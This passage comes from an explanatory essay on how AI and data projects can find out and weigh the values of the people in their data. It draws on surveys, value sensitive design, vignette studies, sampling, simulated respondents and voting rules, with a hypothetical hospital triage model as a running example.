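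Overall, the eight models had the same top five values as the practitioners: fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and accountability. The public's top five included performance instead of fairness. Yamani and colleagues also compared the full rankings of all 12 values, using a measure on which 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. The models' rankings scored 0.69 to 0.88 against the practitioners' and 0.37 to 0.53 against the public's.

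The pattern was weaker in the other tasks. When the models rated values in particular settings, three of the eight were closer to the public than to the practitioners. When they chose between conflicting values, they matched both groups about equally well, because the groups largely agreed. The models are now old, and the human answers date from 2022. Yamani and colleagues suggest that developers' values may enter a model through its training data or the people who rate its answers, but did not test either explanation. Still, a hospital that asked a model what patients want might only get the developers' opinion again.

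### What a shared value means

Jakesch and colleagues gave all participants the same explanation of each value and acknowledge that they did not explore how different groups interpret the values. *From Values to Frameworks* (2026), an interview study of practitioners who work on AI agents, similarly objects that the survey gives little insight into why people put one value above another.

For Chen, Piao and colleagues (2022), in *Practitioners Versus Users*, interpretation was a central question. In 2021 they interviewed 10 practitioners and 20 users of the recommender system on a Chinese platform that sells local services such as meals and travel. Both groups talked about the same values but often had different things in mind:

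| Value | What practitioners worked on | What users wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Ranking items that people like above items they dislike, and raising clicks and purchases | Finding something good before they lost patience |
| Privacy | Using data with permission and removing identifying details | Also no sharing between companies and, for some, no guesses about their personal traits |
| Transparency | A short reason next to each item, such as "delicious and hygienic for eating" | Knowing which personal data the platform uses, and an explanation when something goes wrong |
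| Fairness | Equally good information for all users, and equal exposure for similar items | No price discrimination and no inappropriate promotion |

The difference over accuracy affects what the engineers build. One of their main measures is roughly how often the model ranks an item the user likes above one the user dislikes, and it treats all disliked items alike. But one user explained that she ignored most poor suggestions, whereas a certain food would make her feel too sick to eat anything. A model that shows her this food can score as well as one that shows her something dull. A triage model could also have an excellent average score and still rank Marta's chest pain below a sprained ankle.

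The two groups defined privacy almost identically, but the users worried about more things. One user had given a shop a bad review, and the shopkeeper kept phoning and threatening him to make him withdraw it. He was afraid that the shopkeeper, who knew his location, would turn up in person, a risk that removing names from the training data does not reduce.

Only some of the differences in the table are differences in meaning. Practitioners and users may want much the same from an explanation, and "delicious" may just be a bad explanation. The users also disagreed among themselves. Some had no privacy concerns, and most could accept an opaque system because a poor restaurant recommendation does them little harm. They would presumably be less accepting when choosing a hospital. Chen and colleagues had a small sample of users aged 20 to 40, and a quarter of them were engineers or algorithm researchers.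 Users with less technical knowledge may differ more from the practitioners. The study also left out restaurant and shop owners, whose income depends on the ranking and who may have yet another idea of fairness.

### Intended and enacted values

A team can rank the right values first, understand them as affected people do, and still build something that serves other values. Yamani and colleagues found a small example of this in eight language models. None had put performance in its top five values, but when the models ranked concrete software requirements, performance came first or second in the medical, marketing and streaming examples.

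San Francisco's school district had a similar problem on a larger scale. In 2011 it began using a new algorithm to assign children to schools, partly to reduce segregation. Families could rank any school in the city. At elementary schools, siblings of current pupils had priority, followed by children from the neighbourhoods whose schools had the lowest test scores. The algorithm then matched children to places to satisfy families' rankings as efficiently as possible. In theory, no family could gain by misreporting its preferences.

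By the end of 2018 the Board of Education had found that segregation had increased, and it voted to replace the system. In *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*, Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021) investigated what had gone wrong by studying the district's policy documents, interviewing 13 parents, and analysing 128 Reddit posts and 4,594 kindergarten applications from 2017. They identified four sets of values the district had meant to serve: transparency and simplicity, equity and diversity, good schools, and community.

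The parents in the sample largely shared these values. What failed were the designers' assumptions about how families live and choose:

- For transparency, they assumed that families would understand and accept an explanation of the algorithm. None of the 13 parents felt they clearly understood it, and many people believed that the "lottery", as parents called it, was mostly random.
- For equity, they assumed that every family could make equal use of the right to choose. One mother had no car, and an official suggested a school three blocks uphill for her child, who had special needs.
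- For good schools, they assumed that competition for pupils would improve the weaker ones. Parents relied heavily on reputation, which sometimes reflected racist stereotypes, and unpopular schools struggled to fill their places.
- For community, they assumed that popular schools would have room for local children. Some schools had fewer places than there were children in their own area.

By its own standard, the algorithm worked well for the children it was supposed to help. In 2017, 96% of those with neighbourhood priority got their first choice, compared with 58% of other children. But they enrolled in schools where, on average, 45% of third graders met the state's expectations in English, while the figure for other children's schools was 57%. (It was only 32% at the average school in their own neighbourhoods, so the priority did do some good.)

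The algorithm could satisfy preferences without reducing segregation. Suppose 100 poor families have no car and rank the school around the corner first, while 100 richer families prefer a school across town. If each school has 100 places, all 200 children get their first choice and neither school is mixed. Asking the parents how they planned to get to school might have uncovered this problem, but asking whether they valued equity would not have, because most would have said yes.

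The algorithm may not have caused the rise in segregation, since the city also changed in those years. The shared values are mainly those of the district and fairly well-off parents. Of the twelve interviewed parents who gave details about themselves, only one reported a low income, and every household included someone with a bachelor's degree. Poorer families might have understood equity as better schools close to home. Robertson and colleagues point out that an algorithm based on satisfying individual choices cannot effectively support that aim.

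### Whether the project should exist

Many consultations begin after somebody has decided to build the system. Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, asked people whether such a system should exist at all. Child welfare agencies in several US states use government records to predict which families might harm their children, mostly to help staff decide whom to investigate. The researchers held seven online workshops with 35 people, mainly caseworkers and parents with experience of the child welfare system, including some who had been both.

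Of the 32 who answered a survey question on whether such tools would lead to better outcomes, 19 disagreed, 5 agreed and 8 were neutral. Many expected the tools to increase surveillance of poor and Black families without giving them more support. They suggested giving the money to families directly, or hiring and training caseworkers better and reducing their caseloads. Some wanted to use the data to scrutinize the agency itself. One participant, who ran a private child welfare agency, argued that if a family has had six cases, the system has failed to help it six times.

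Stapleton and colleagues report in an appendix that 19 participants moved from neutral to disagreement on this question between the surveys before and after the workshop. So most of the opposition seems to have formed during the workshops. Participants may have disliked what they learned about how the tools work, or the discussion may have swayed them.

Parents and caseworkers often agreed, and the caseworkers criticised the child welfare system more than the researchers had expected. Two participants who worked in child welfare wanted to abolish the system but keep the predictive tools, while one parent wanted to reform the system and abolish the tools. At some agencies, the managers who buy the software may disagree with their own caseworkers more than the caseworkers disagree with parents.

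How much opposition a team hears also depends on what it asks. In an earlier study, which Stapleton and colleagues discuss, Brown and others worked with a child welfare agency and asked similar people about specific design choices. Those participants were also uneasy about the tools, but the researchers recommended more transparency and better communication. People who can comment only on the details of a system have no obvious way to reject it, and a team could easily mistake their suggestions for consent.

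Stapleton and colleagues recruited partly through an organisation for affected parents and partly through personal contacts, which probably attracted critics. Few of their participants had grown up in foster care, and none were under 18. A child the agency had failed to protect might think differently about a tool that could have flagged the case.

### Disagreements about facts, stakes and trust

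Parents who reject the child-welfare tool may disagree with the agency about whether it would protect children, rather than about values, since both presumably want children to be safe. Trust also matters, as 26 participants did not trust the agency to make unbiased decisions and only one did. If a trial showed that the tool prevented injuries without leading to more investigations of innocent families, some opponents would probably change their minds. Those who still objected, perhaps because they think the state should not calculate scores for parents at all, would hold different values from the agency.

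Surveys of experts and the public raise the same difficulty. McClain and colleagues questioned 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024 and found that 56% of the experts but only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. This is a difference in forecasts, and the groups gave almost identical answers to some questions closer to values. About 55% of each wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives, and 55% of each were highly concerned about biased decisions. They differed on others, such as the loss of human connection, which highly concerned 57% of the public but 37% of the experts.

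About three quarters of the experts also thought AI would benefit them personally, compared with a quarter of the public. Two people with the same values can reasonably disagree about a system that may raise one's salary and eliminate the other's job.

Experts and the public sometimes make similar forecasts. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. Both groups thought it unlikely that AI systems have subjective experience today, but more likely than not that they will by the end of the century. So a project team can't assume that its members differ from the public on any given question.

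It also cannot assume that its data subjects resemble the public. Jakesch and colleagues asked US residents to imagine a clinic that used AI, so the clinic held none of their records. If 2% of adults have had a doctor dismiss a physical illness because of their psychiatric history, as Marta did, a representative sample of 743 would include about 15 of them, too few to change the averages much. The child-welfare workshops reached people with direct experience, but they were volunteers. None of these studies put the same questions to a project's team and a random sample of the people in its data. At the hospital, that would mean giving the same questionnaire to the developers and to several hundred randomly chosen patients from the 200,000 past patients.

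## Whether the values of data subjects can be found out by asking

A hospital that sends a questionnaire to past patients assumes that they already have answers to give. Most people do know whether they would want a doctor to tell them bad news. But few have considered whether a triage model should use their psychiatric history, and someone who first sees that question on a form may make up an answer on the spot, based partly on how the question is worded.

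### Fully formed and constructed values

In *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* (1991), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described a range of possibilities for how well formed people's values are. At one end, people have a well-formed value for almost anything a researcher might ask about. At the other, they have only a few basic values and must work out what these imply for each new question. In between, they hold stable views on parts of a question but have never put them together. He quotes a survey question that asked people to remember the last time they had tired easily and say what they would have paid to avoid it that one time. People can answer such a question even though hardly any of them can have had a sum in mind before being asked.

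If patients' values are fully formed, the hospital should measure them without disturbing them, using neutral wording, private answers and a large random sample. A long discussion beforehand would bias the results. If patients construct their values as they answer, a quick neutral question is unsuitable because they respond before they have thought about the issue. The hospital should then explain the model, present arguments from several sides and let people change their minds.

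*Valuing Environmental Resources* (Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1993) compares a researcher who asks people about their values to an architect who helps to build a defensible statement of value, rather than an archaeologist who digs up one that was already there. An early example of this approach is the public value forum, which combined focus groups with formal techniques for weighing objectives. *Eliciting Public Values for Complex Policy Decisions* (Keeney, von Winterfeldt and Eppel) describes a trial of the forum with two groups of West Germans on long-term energy policy. Organisers have values of their own, though, and participants could leave such a session having adopted them.

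Much of the evidence that people construct their preferences comes from gambling experiments. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), describes one that he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Players compared two bets:

- an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, and otherwise a loss of 24 chips
- a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips, and otherwise a loss of 5 chips

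Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, and players chose them about equally often. But when players named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the long shot higher 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% priced the long shot higher. This is probably because people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it too little, whereas people choosing between bets focus more on the odds. Similarly, if a hospital asked patients what payment they would want for their records, the question might make them think about money, whereas a choice between two privacy rules would make them think about something else.

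People can give inconsistent answers even when their preferences are stable. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues point out in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) that all such answers are noisy, and that some kinds of question may produce more noise than others. For example, if every player slightly prefers the safer of two bets, 90% might pick it when choosing is easy, but only 60% might price it higher when naming a price is hard. The two methods would differ by 30 percentage points without any change in preferences. After allowing for these differences in noise, they found that between 80% and 90% of the experiments they reanalysed were compatible with stable preferences.

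They could run a stricter test on data in which the same people had both made choices and named values. This test rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groupings of the data, though their assumptions about the noise may partly explain this. The deviations had no consistent direction overall, so a survey designer could not remove them with a standard correction.

Casino bets are also very different from privacy or dignity. Marta wants medical staff to believe her because a doctor once missed her gallstones, and she would probably say so however the question was worded. Her answer to the checkbox about psychiatric notes might change with the wording, because she had to decide then and there what her value implied for a database. This mix of stable values and answers worked out on the spot is close to the middle of Fischhoff's range, and it seems a reasonable working assumption for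 most data projects. A team should therefore ask about experiences and reasons first, and treat opinions on particular fields or thresholds as provisional.

Large surveys can do some of this too. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (2024) describes a method in which participants explain their choices, and software prompts them to clarify if a choice and its explanation point to different values.

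### The three investigations of value sensitive design

Value sensitive design involves three kinds of study, which its founders call investigations. In the conceptual investigation, the team works out whom the system affects and what values such as privacy mean. In the empirical investigation, it interviews, surveys or observes people. In the technical investigation, it examines how features of the technology support or obstruct people's values. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) describes the process as iterative, so the team can revise its definitions after a surprise in an interview.

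The developers at the hospital might start by assuming that privacy is the main value at stake, then learn from interviews that patients with a psychiatric diagnosis are more afraid that staff won't believe them than of losing their privacy. The developers then test the model on these patients' records. They produce working definitions, a list of places where values conflict and some changes to the design.

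Friedman and colleagues describe 14 methods that a team can use. In a typical interview, the researcher asks whether it is "all right or not all right" for a technology to have some feature, and then why. The researcher may also describe two people with opposite opinions and ask which of them the interviewee is closer to, which probably makes an unpopular opinion easier to admit. Researchers can also vary one detail at a time. In a study of online public records, they asked people how comfortable they would be with searches by state, by city, by neighbourhood or by home address.

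Teams should also distinguish between the project's official values, the designers' own values and those of stakeholders. The designers of UrbanSim, the city simulation, tended to favour the environment, but the project was committed to representing all sides. So they scheduled regular design reviews to keep their own leanings from dominating the project.

The weakness of starting with conceptual work is that a team may settle which values matter before it has met anyone. Kegalle and colleagues report that in 2009 Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche drew on three case studies to argue for doing fieldwork first and letting values emerge from people's lives.

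However, no team can start without preconceptions. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) gives the example of integrity. To find out whether someone values integrity, a researcher has to ask about particular trade-offs, such as telling the truth when a lie would be kinder, and choosing those questions requires some idea of what integrity is. The team can at least write down its idea beforehand, so that it notices when interviewees mean something else.

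### Ranking a fixed list

The cheapest method is to ask people to rank or rate a list of values. A team can then compare the averages across groups. For example, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, surveyed 109 people about the system prompts of AI chatbots, which are standing instructions that users usually cannot see. Respondents most wanted these instructions to reflect privacy and freedom from bias. As with other rankings, a developer cannot tell from this one what respondents meant by privacy.

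Explaining each item helps, but the explanation can change its meaning. The workshops in *Decision Support System for Technology Opportunity Discovery* (2026) used 56 values from a survey by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, and the researchers added new descriptions so that participants would understand the values in the same way. Schwartz had described authority as "the right to lead or command". The new description was "Feeling a sense of leadership", which someone could easily want without wanting to command anyone.

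People also cannot rank a value that is missing from the list. Marta might search all 56 values for her wish to be believed, fail to find it and choose "social recognition" instead. A developer who read that answer would be unlikely to think of gallstones. *The Value-Sensitive Conversational Agent Co-Design Framework* (2023) reports that researchers generally prefer to draw values from stakeholders, because ready-made values fit some groups and settings badly and are often too abstract to implement. A list is more useful after interviews have shown which values belong on it.

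### Open interviews and photo diaries

Asking people outright what their values are rarely works. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) points out that they usually reply with goals, rules or slogans. The researchers therefore built a GPT-4 chatbot that asked participants what they paid attention to when making a certain kind of choice. If participants got stuck, it could ask for a story from their own lives. The chatbot then turned the answers into a short "values card", which participants could edit until they were satisfied. Editing is a useful safeguard, although some people will probably approve a well-written card that goes beyond what they meant.

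Satterfield (2001), in *In Search of Value Literacy*, also explored stories as an alternative to direct questions, in her case about environmental values.

In a photo diary, participants take pictures of their daily lives and later explain them to an interviewer. Marta might photograph the folder of test results she brings to every appointment in case a doctor doubts her. This gives the interviewer something concrete to ask about, on a subject Marta chose herself. Arzberger, Lagos Rojas and Colombo have developed a variant with AI-generated images to explore how people's identities and experiences shape what a value means to them. Participants can use it to discuss things they can't photograph, such as a future hospital, but some of the ideas then come from the image generator.

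The team must then interpret the transcripts and pictures these methods produce. One analyst might file Marta's folder under "control" and another under "trust". Interviews also take a long time to conduct and analyse, so samples are usually small and can miss rare values. If one patient in ten holds a value and would mention it, a team that interviews 20 randomly chosen patients has an 88% chance of hearing about it (1 − 0.9²⁰). If only one in fifty holds it, the chance falls to 33%, and the team would need about 114 interviews to raise it to 90%.

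### Value scenarios

Patients who have never seen a triage score may need help imagining one. A value scenario is a short story about a technology in use that emphasizes effects designers often overlook, such as those on non-users or those that appear only after years of widespread use. A story about the triage model could be set ten years from now, when every hospital in the region uses it and a man with few entries in his medical record scores too low at all of them. Participants discuss the story, and the team notes which values come up.

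Participants can also write the stories. In one study that Friedman and colleagues describe, homeless young people wrote scenarios about mobile phones and safety, from which the researchers learned what the writers considered important. In another, on phone apps for monitoring teenagers, participants first imagined being a parent who uses the app. They then imagined being an indirect stakeholder, a parent whose child has a friend with such an app.

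The main risk is that people respond to the plot. If the man in the triage story dies, they will probably talk about safety, and if his employer sees the score, they will talk about privacy. Several stories with different endings reduce this problem. Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, propose a more systematic way of producing them for self-driving vehicles, in five steps:

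1. Developers write down rough assumptions about what people value.
2. They model how the vehicle and the people around it behave.
3. They use simulation or a similar analysis to search for situations in which values conflict.
4. They discuss these situations with stakeholders.
5. They revise the assumptions and the model, and repeat the search.

In one hypothetical example, a vehicle passes a cyclist at a legal distance that still feels too close. Showing cyclists the same situation with a different road surface or in different light might reveal that splashing water or noise bothers them. The example doesn't show whether real cyclists would mention these things.

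### Vignette surveys and contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity judges a flow of information by whether it fits the setting. The theory is well suited to surveys because it breaks each flow into parts: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the conditions under which it passes, such as consent or a legal duty. In a vignette survey, researchers write short descriptions of data flows, change one or more parts at a time and ask people how acceptable each version is. *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity* (Apthorpe and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 1,731 US adults about 3,840 flows in this way, in less than six hours and for $2,800.

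The hospital could use the method to ask about psychiatric history. Suppose it varies the recipient and the purpose, which researchers can treat as one of the conditions, and keeps everything else the same. Patients rate each version from 0 (completely unacceptable) to 10 (completely acceptable). These average ratings are invented:

| Recipient | To improve triage | To predict who will leave bills unpaid |
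|---|---|---|
| The hospital's own developers | 8 | 4 |
| An outside software company | 7 | 1 |

To find the effect of the purpose, the team averages each column and subtracts:

(8 + 7)/2 − (4 + 1)/2 = 7.5 − 2.5 = 5 points

For the effect of the recipient, it does the same with the rows:

(8 + 4)/2 − (7 + 1)/2 = 6 − 4 = 2 points

The purpose matters two and a half times as much as the recipient. The two factors also interact, because giving the data to an outside company lowers the score by only 1 point when the purpose is triage but by 3 points when it is collecting unpaid bills. If the hospital can adopt only one new rule, banning the use of the records for billing would address more of these patients' objections than banning outside companies.

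The number of combinations grows quickly with more factors. Five factors with four versions each would give 1,024 vignettes, so researchers give each respondent a random handful to rate and estimate the effects from everyone's answers together.

Averages can hide strong disagreement. An average of 7 may mean that everybody answered 7, or that 70% answered 10 and 30% answered 0. Vignettes also cover only the factors the researchers thought of. People who are used to intrusive checks, like the benefit claimant Ruth, may rate them as acceptable for that reason alone.

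### Patients' values on a consent screen

Leimstädtner and colleagues used several methods to study how German patients decide whether to donate their medical data to research. University hospitals ask for permission with a national consent form of six to nine pages. The researchers first held three workshops, one with five patient representatives and two with eleven inpatients in total from a psychosomatic unit. Participants filled in a questionnaire about their values, mapped how these related to the people and organisations involved, and designed an ideal way to donate data.

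The patients generally saw sharing medical data as essential for healthcare, but they were tired of repeated requests for consent and felt they were losing ownership of their data. The researchers concluded that a consent screen should be transparent, let patients decide for themselves and give them a chance to reflect.

They then built such a screen and tested it online with 227 crowdworkers, who imagined that they were sharing health data. Everyone chose among the same data-sharing options and then had to wait ten seconds before confirming. The groups differed in two ways:

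| Group | Privacy questionnaire | Message during the wait | Average mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reminder | After choosing | Please think again | 0.62 |
| Questionnaire first | Before choosing | Please think again | 0.56 |
| Value prompt | Before choosing | How well your choices match your answers | 0.54 |

The mismatch is the gap between a person's privacy concerns and their final choices, where 0 is a perfect match. The value prompt did significantly better than the plain reminder (p = 0.018) but not significantly better than filling in the questionnaire first (p = 0.281). Its advantage was clearest among people with above-average privacy concerns. Even the significant difference from the plain reminder is fragile, because the researchers ran six main tests without correcting for the number of tests, and a common correction would have required a p-value below about 0.008.

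The mismatch score also has a conceptual problem. Someone who worries a lot about privacy and still shares everything gets a poor score, even if she has thought it over and cares more about medical research.

Seven experts, two of them doctors, later reviewed a paper prototype. They objected to calculating a score from patients' values, because a hospital should not process more personal data than it needs. The medical experts also warned that patients might take the word "values" to mean blood values. The researchers replaced the questionnaire and score with open questions, and showed patients their answers again before they confirmed them.

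Twelve inpatients then tried the new version. One said that helping others mattered most, but that uncertainty about the role of health insurers had "ruined it all". Another wanted to sign at once and thought 15 minutes was far too long to spend on the privacy policy. A hospital that looked only at patients' decisions could easily conclude that people like the first patient do not value research.

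All the inpatients came from one unit, and medical staff there recruited them. Patients may find it hard to refuse a request from the people treating them, or to criticise the hospital's research while their doctors are nearby.

### Finding the people to ask

A team with a list of its data subjects can avoid some of this by inviting people at random. With 400 randomly chosen respondents, the margin of error is about five percentage points, whether a hospital has 200,000 past patients or 20 million.

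Small groups may need a larger share of the sample than they have of the population. Suppose 10% of the past patients have a psychiatric diagnosis. A random sample of 400 would include only about 40 of them, so the hospital draws 200 from this group and 200 from everyone else. If 60% of the first group and 20% of the second object to the use of psychiatric history, the estimate for all patients is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 20% = 24%. The hospital should also report the 60%, since the model would use the first group's psychiatric history.

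Non-response is usually a bigger problem than sample size. If a quarter of the patients invited to a survey reply and 60% of those who reply object, the share of objectors among everyone invited could be anything from 15% to 90%. Payment, reminders and translated questionnaires can bring in more replies.

Developers who hold only anonymised records cannot contact the people in them. But the hospital that supplied the records often still has the names, and it can invite patients to take part without giving their names to the developers. For text scraped from the web, a team could pick pages at random and try to trace their authors. Somebody who wrote 100 pages is 100 times as likely to be picked as somebody who wrote one, so the team would have to give prolific authors proportionally less weight. Many authors will remain untraceable, and those who hid their names may care about privacy more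 than most.

Other affected people are on no list. The hospital could find people like the newcomer to the emergency department by sampling residents of the area it serves. But people who sleep rough or have no residence permit may avoid both hospitals and surveys. Researchers can try to reach them by visiting the places where they gather, at times chosen at random. Researchers can also use respondent-driven sampling, in which a few participants each invite a limited number of acquaintances, who then invite others. People with many acquaintances are more likely to be invited, so the analysts give their answers less weight. The method still misses anyone with no contacts in the group.

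A team needs a good sample even if it invites everyone to take part. Gregory argues that organisers who give hundreds or thousands of people ten to fifteen minutes each before a panel are implicitly asking for superficial answers, and end up with long lists of undifferentiated concerns. With a limited budget, a team could interview 20 or 30 people at length to find out which values are at stake, then survey several hundred to see how common each one is.

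### Personas, advocates and simulated respondents

Teams that cannot or will not ask people can use several substitutes. One is the persona, a fictional user such as "Anna, 68, diabetic, dislikes apps", whom the designers keep in mind as they work. Personas based on interviews can help a team remember what real people said, but invented ones mostly reflect what the team already believed.

Using a language model to simulate people's answers can introduce other errors. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li and colleagues (2025) used personas to simulate US elections and opinion surveys, and the results could differ considerably from reality. The simulated votes shifted further left as the model wrote more of each persona's description.

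Experts can also try to infer people's values. Sutcliffe, Sawyer and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the potential impact of values on requirements and software engineering*, did this for two versions of England's Covid-19 contact-tracing app, using a list of values and their own judgement. They rated the second version better, partly because it did not send personal and contact data to a central database. It was also more popular, with uptake of about 35% in early figures, compared with about 20% for the first version, which had a target of 60%. But they concluded that values alone could not explain why people did or did not download the apps.

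An advocate, such as a patients' organisation, has usually met many people in the same position and can argue with developers. But even close relatives find it difficult to guess what another person wants. In a 2006 review of 16 studies, Shalowitz and colleagues found that family members and other surrogates correctly predicted patients' treatment preferences 68% of the time. A patients' organisation may know better than a relative what patients commonly want, though people who join one often have stronger views or more experience of illness than most patients.

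The newest substitute for asking people is a language model that answers as if it were a particular person. *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (2024) tested whether models could predict some of a person's answers to the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, from their other answers. The models were right only 55% to 65% of the time.

More detailed information does not necessarily solve the problem. Peng, Toubia and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, used extensive data on members of a US survey panel to build a simulated "twin" of each person. In 19 studies, they asked the people and their twins the same questions. The average correlation between a person's answers and the twin's was about 0.2, where 1 would be perfect, and the twins' answers varied less than the people's. The twins were also more accurate for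 participants who were better educated, richer and politically moderate, which would be a serious drawback for a municipality that wanted to simulate its benefit claimants.

Models may also describe a group as outsiders see it. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities, and found that the models tended to misrepresent groups and understate the differences within them. One likely reason is that models often learn about a group from text written by people outside it. Models have also ranked values more as AI practitioners do than as the public does.

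Simulation does not avoid the problem of wording either. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which is about the values that models themselves express, warns that forcing a model to choose between two options makes its answers highly sensitive to framing. It cites work in which models favoured different values when they did not have to pick one of two answers.

Developers have since released much stronger models, which may imitate people better. A team could check whether they can imitate its own data subjects only by asking a good sample of those people the same questions, which would already give it most of the answers it wanted. Simulated patients are more useful before the survey, for instance to catch ambiguous questions.

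## How conflicting answers are turned into one decision

Even if a hospital asks a good sample of patients good questions, their answers will conflict with each other and with what its developers want. Somebody has to combine these views into one decision. Changing the voting rule, the voters or the options can change the result, even if nobody changes their mind.

### Eleven ballots and three winners

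Suppose the hospital can use no triage model (A), a limited model that sees only a patient's complaint and vital signs (B), or a full model that sees the whole record, including psychiatric history (C). Eleven people rank these options:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five members of the project team | C | B | A |
| Four data subjects | A | B | C |
| Two advocates from a patients' organisation | B | A | C |

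If the hospital counts only first choices, C wins, although six of the eleven voters rank it last. In a run-off, B drops out because it has the fewest first choices. The advocates' votes then pass to A, which beats C. In a Borda count, each voter gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their third. B wins this count because nobody ranks it last.

| Method | A | B | C | Winner |
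|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choices | 4 | 2 | 5 | C |
| Run-off | 6 | Out | 5 | A |
| Borda count | 10 | 13 | 10 | B |
| Borda count, data subjects and advocates only | 10 | 8 | 0 | A |
| Borda count, team and advocates only | 2 | 9 | 10 | C |

Three common voting rules produce three different winners from the same ballots, and a Borda count can elect any of the three options depending on who votes. In the last row, the advocates, who have to speak for data subjects with no vote of their own, rank C last but cannot stop it from winning.

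Whoever writes the list of options can also affect the result. Suppose the team adds option D, the same full model from a more expensive supplier, and everyone ranks it directly below C. A first place is now worth 3 points. C wins with 21 points, against 19 for B, 16 for A and 10 for D, because the team's members now rank two options above B instead of one.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule for combining people's rankings can always meet a few seemingly modest conditions. One is that the group's ranking of B and C should depend only on how people compare those two. The Borda count violated this condition when D was added. A team therefore has to choose a rule and defend it, preferably before anyone has seen the ballots.

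B looks like a fair compromise here. It would also win a straight vote against A, by 7 to 4, or against C, by 6 to 5. But rankings don't show how much is at stake for each voter. If nurses take patients less seriously after reading about a past depression, the data subjects suffer, not the developers. Anyone who thinks people should have a say in proportion to their stake would give the data subjects' ballots more weight. If each of those ballots counts twice, A wins the Borda count by 18 points to 17.

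### WeBuildAI and the food donations

412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food from shops and other donors, and volunteers drive it to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. On a busy day, each dispatcher had to place more than 100 donations. A fifth of the recipient organisations got 70% of all donations, often because dispatchers chose whatever was convenient. The non-profit wanted an algorithm to share out the food more evenly, but this could mean longer drives for the volunteers.

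Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, let the people involved settle this trade-off. They recruited three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six people from donors. The process took a year:

1. The researchers used earlier interviews to choose the factors that should count, such as travel time, the poverty rate and the date of an organisation's last donation.
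2. Each participant compared 40 to 50 random pairs of possible recipients, and software worked out how much weight that person gave each factor.
3. Participants could also write their own scoring rules, then choose whichever of the two models represented them better.
4. For every new donation, each person's model ranks all the available recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings.
5. A dispatcher sees the top twelve, along with how each group ranked them, and makes the final decision.

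Fifteen people compared a model based on their own rules with one that software had learned from their answers about pairs, and ten preferred the learned model. One man kept his own rules because he thought a policy should start from principles, even though they predicted 76% of his answers to new questions and the learned model predicted 90%. A staff member's rules favoured poorer neighbourhoods, while her answers about pairs gave more weight to travel time. She chose the learned model because she thought it was more realistic. As with other kinds of elicitation, the method affected which values people expressed.

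Participants also decided how much each group's vote should count. According to *WeBuildAI*, they gave an average of 46% of the voting weight to the staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors, mainly because the staff knew the whole operation. Since three employees shared 46% and eight recipients shared 24%, one employee had about five times as much influence as one recipient. These weights reflect expertise and could easily differ from weights based on how much each group had at stake.

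The researchers then reran 1,760 donations from 2018 in a simulation. The half of the organisations that received the least would have got about 20% of the donations instead of 5%, and the median trip would have been slightly shorter, at 5.5 miles instead of 6.15. The simulation cannot show whether volunteers would have accepted the new trips, but it suggests that a vote among people with different priorities can produce coherent decisions.

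The people who eat the food had no vote. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients usually didn't know how the food reached them, that 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them, and that staff at the recipient organisations could represent their interests. These reasons are understandable, but at the hospital they would also exclude Marta, who has never seen a triage score, and leave nurses to speak for her. If pantry staff prefer large, regular deliveries and their clients would rather have fresh food, no voting rule will reveal the clients' preference.

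The method works better for people who are not good at arguing, because a shy volunteer's model votes just as often as an eloquent one's. But participants need time, and eight of the 23 dropped out after the first session or two. All but one of the participants were white.

*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) later suggested using the same Borda voting step to combine AI models contributed by different people, although its researchers assembled and ran their own system centrally.

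### Citizen panels

Unlike a vote, which takes people's opinions as they are, a citizen panel gives them a chance to change their minds first. openresearch.amsterdam's *Citizen panel* quotes the political theorist Mark Brown, who defines such panels as temporary bodies in which lay people deliberate with the help of expert advice. The panels were originally modelled on juries.

Organisers typically choose panel members by lottery, adjusted so that the panel resembles the population. Members read background material and question experts who disagree with each other. They then talk in small groups, draft recommendations, and either vote on them or look for a consensus. The European Commission's panels alternate between groups of about 12 and meetings of the whole panel.

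In 2024, Amsterdam set up a panel for a project on recognising objects in images of public space. The city designed the panel with help from a 2023 survey of residents, and the panel works with experts and civil servants throughout research and development. Amsterdam's Participation Council, which includes welfare recipients, advised on a welfare algorithm in a similar way. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the object-recognition panel has developed a nuanced understanding of the technology. This approach takes a good deal of everyone's time, and the city hears in depth from one group instead of from a broader public.

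A panel can also propose options that were not on the ballot. Some of the people who ranked A, B and C would probably prefer a model that uses psychiatric history but hides it from the nurse.

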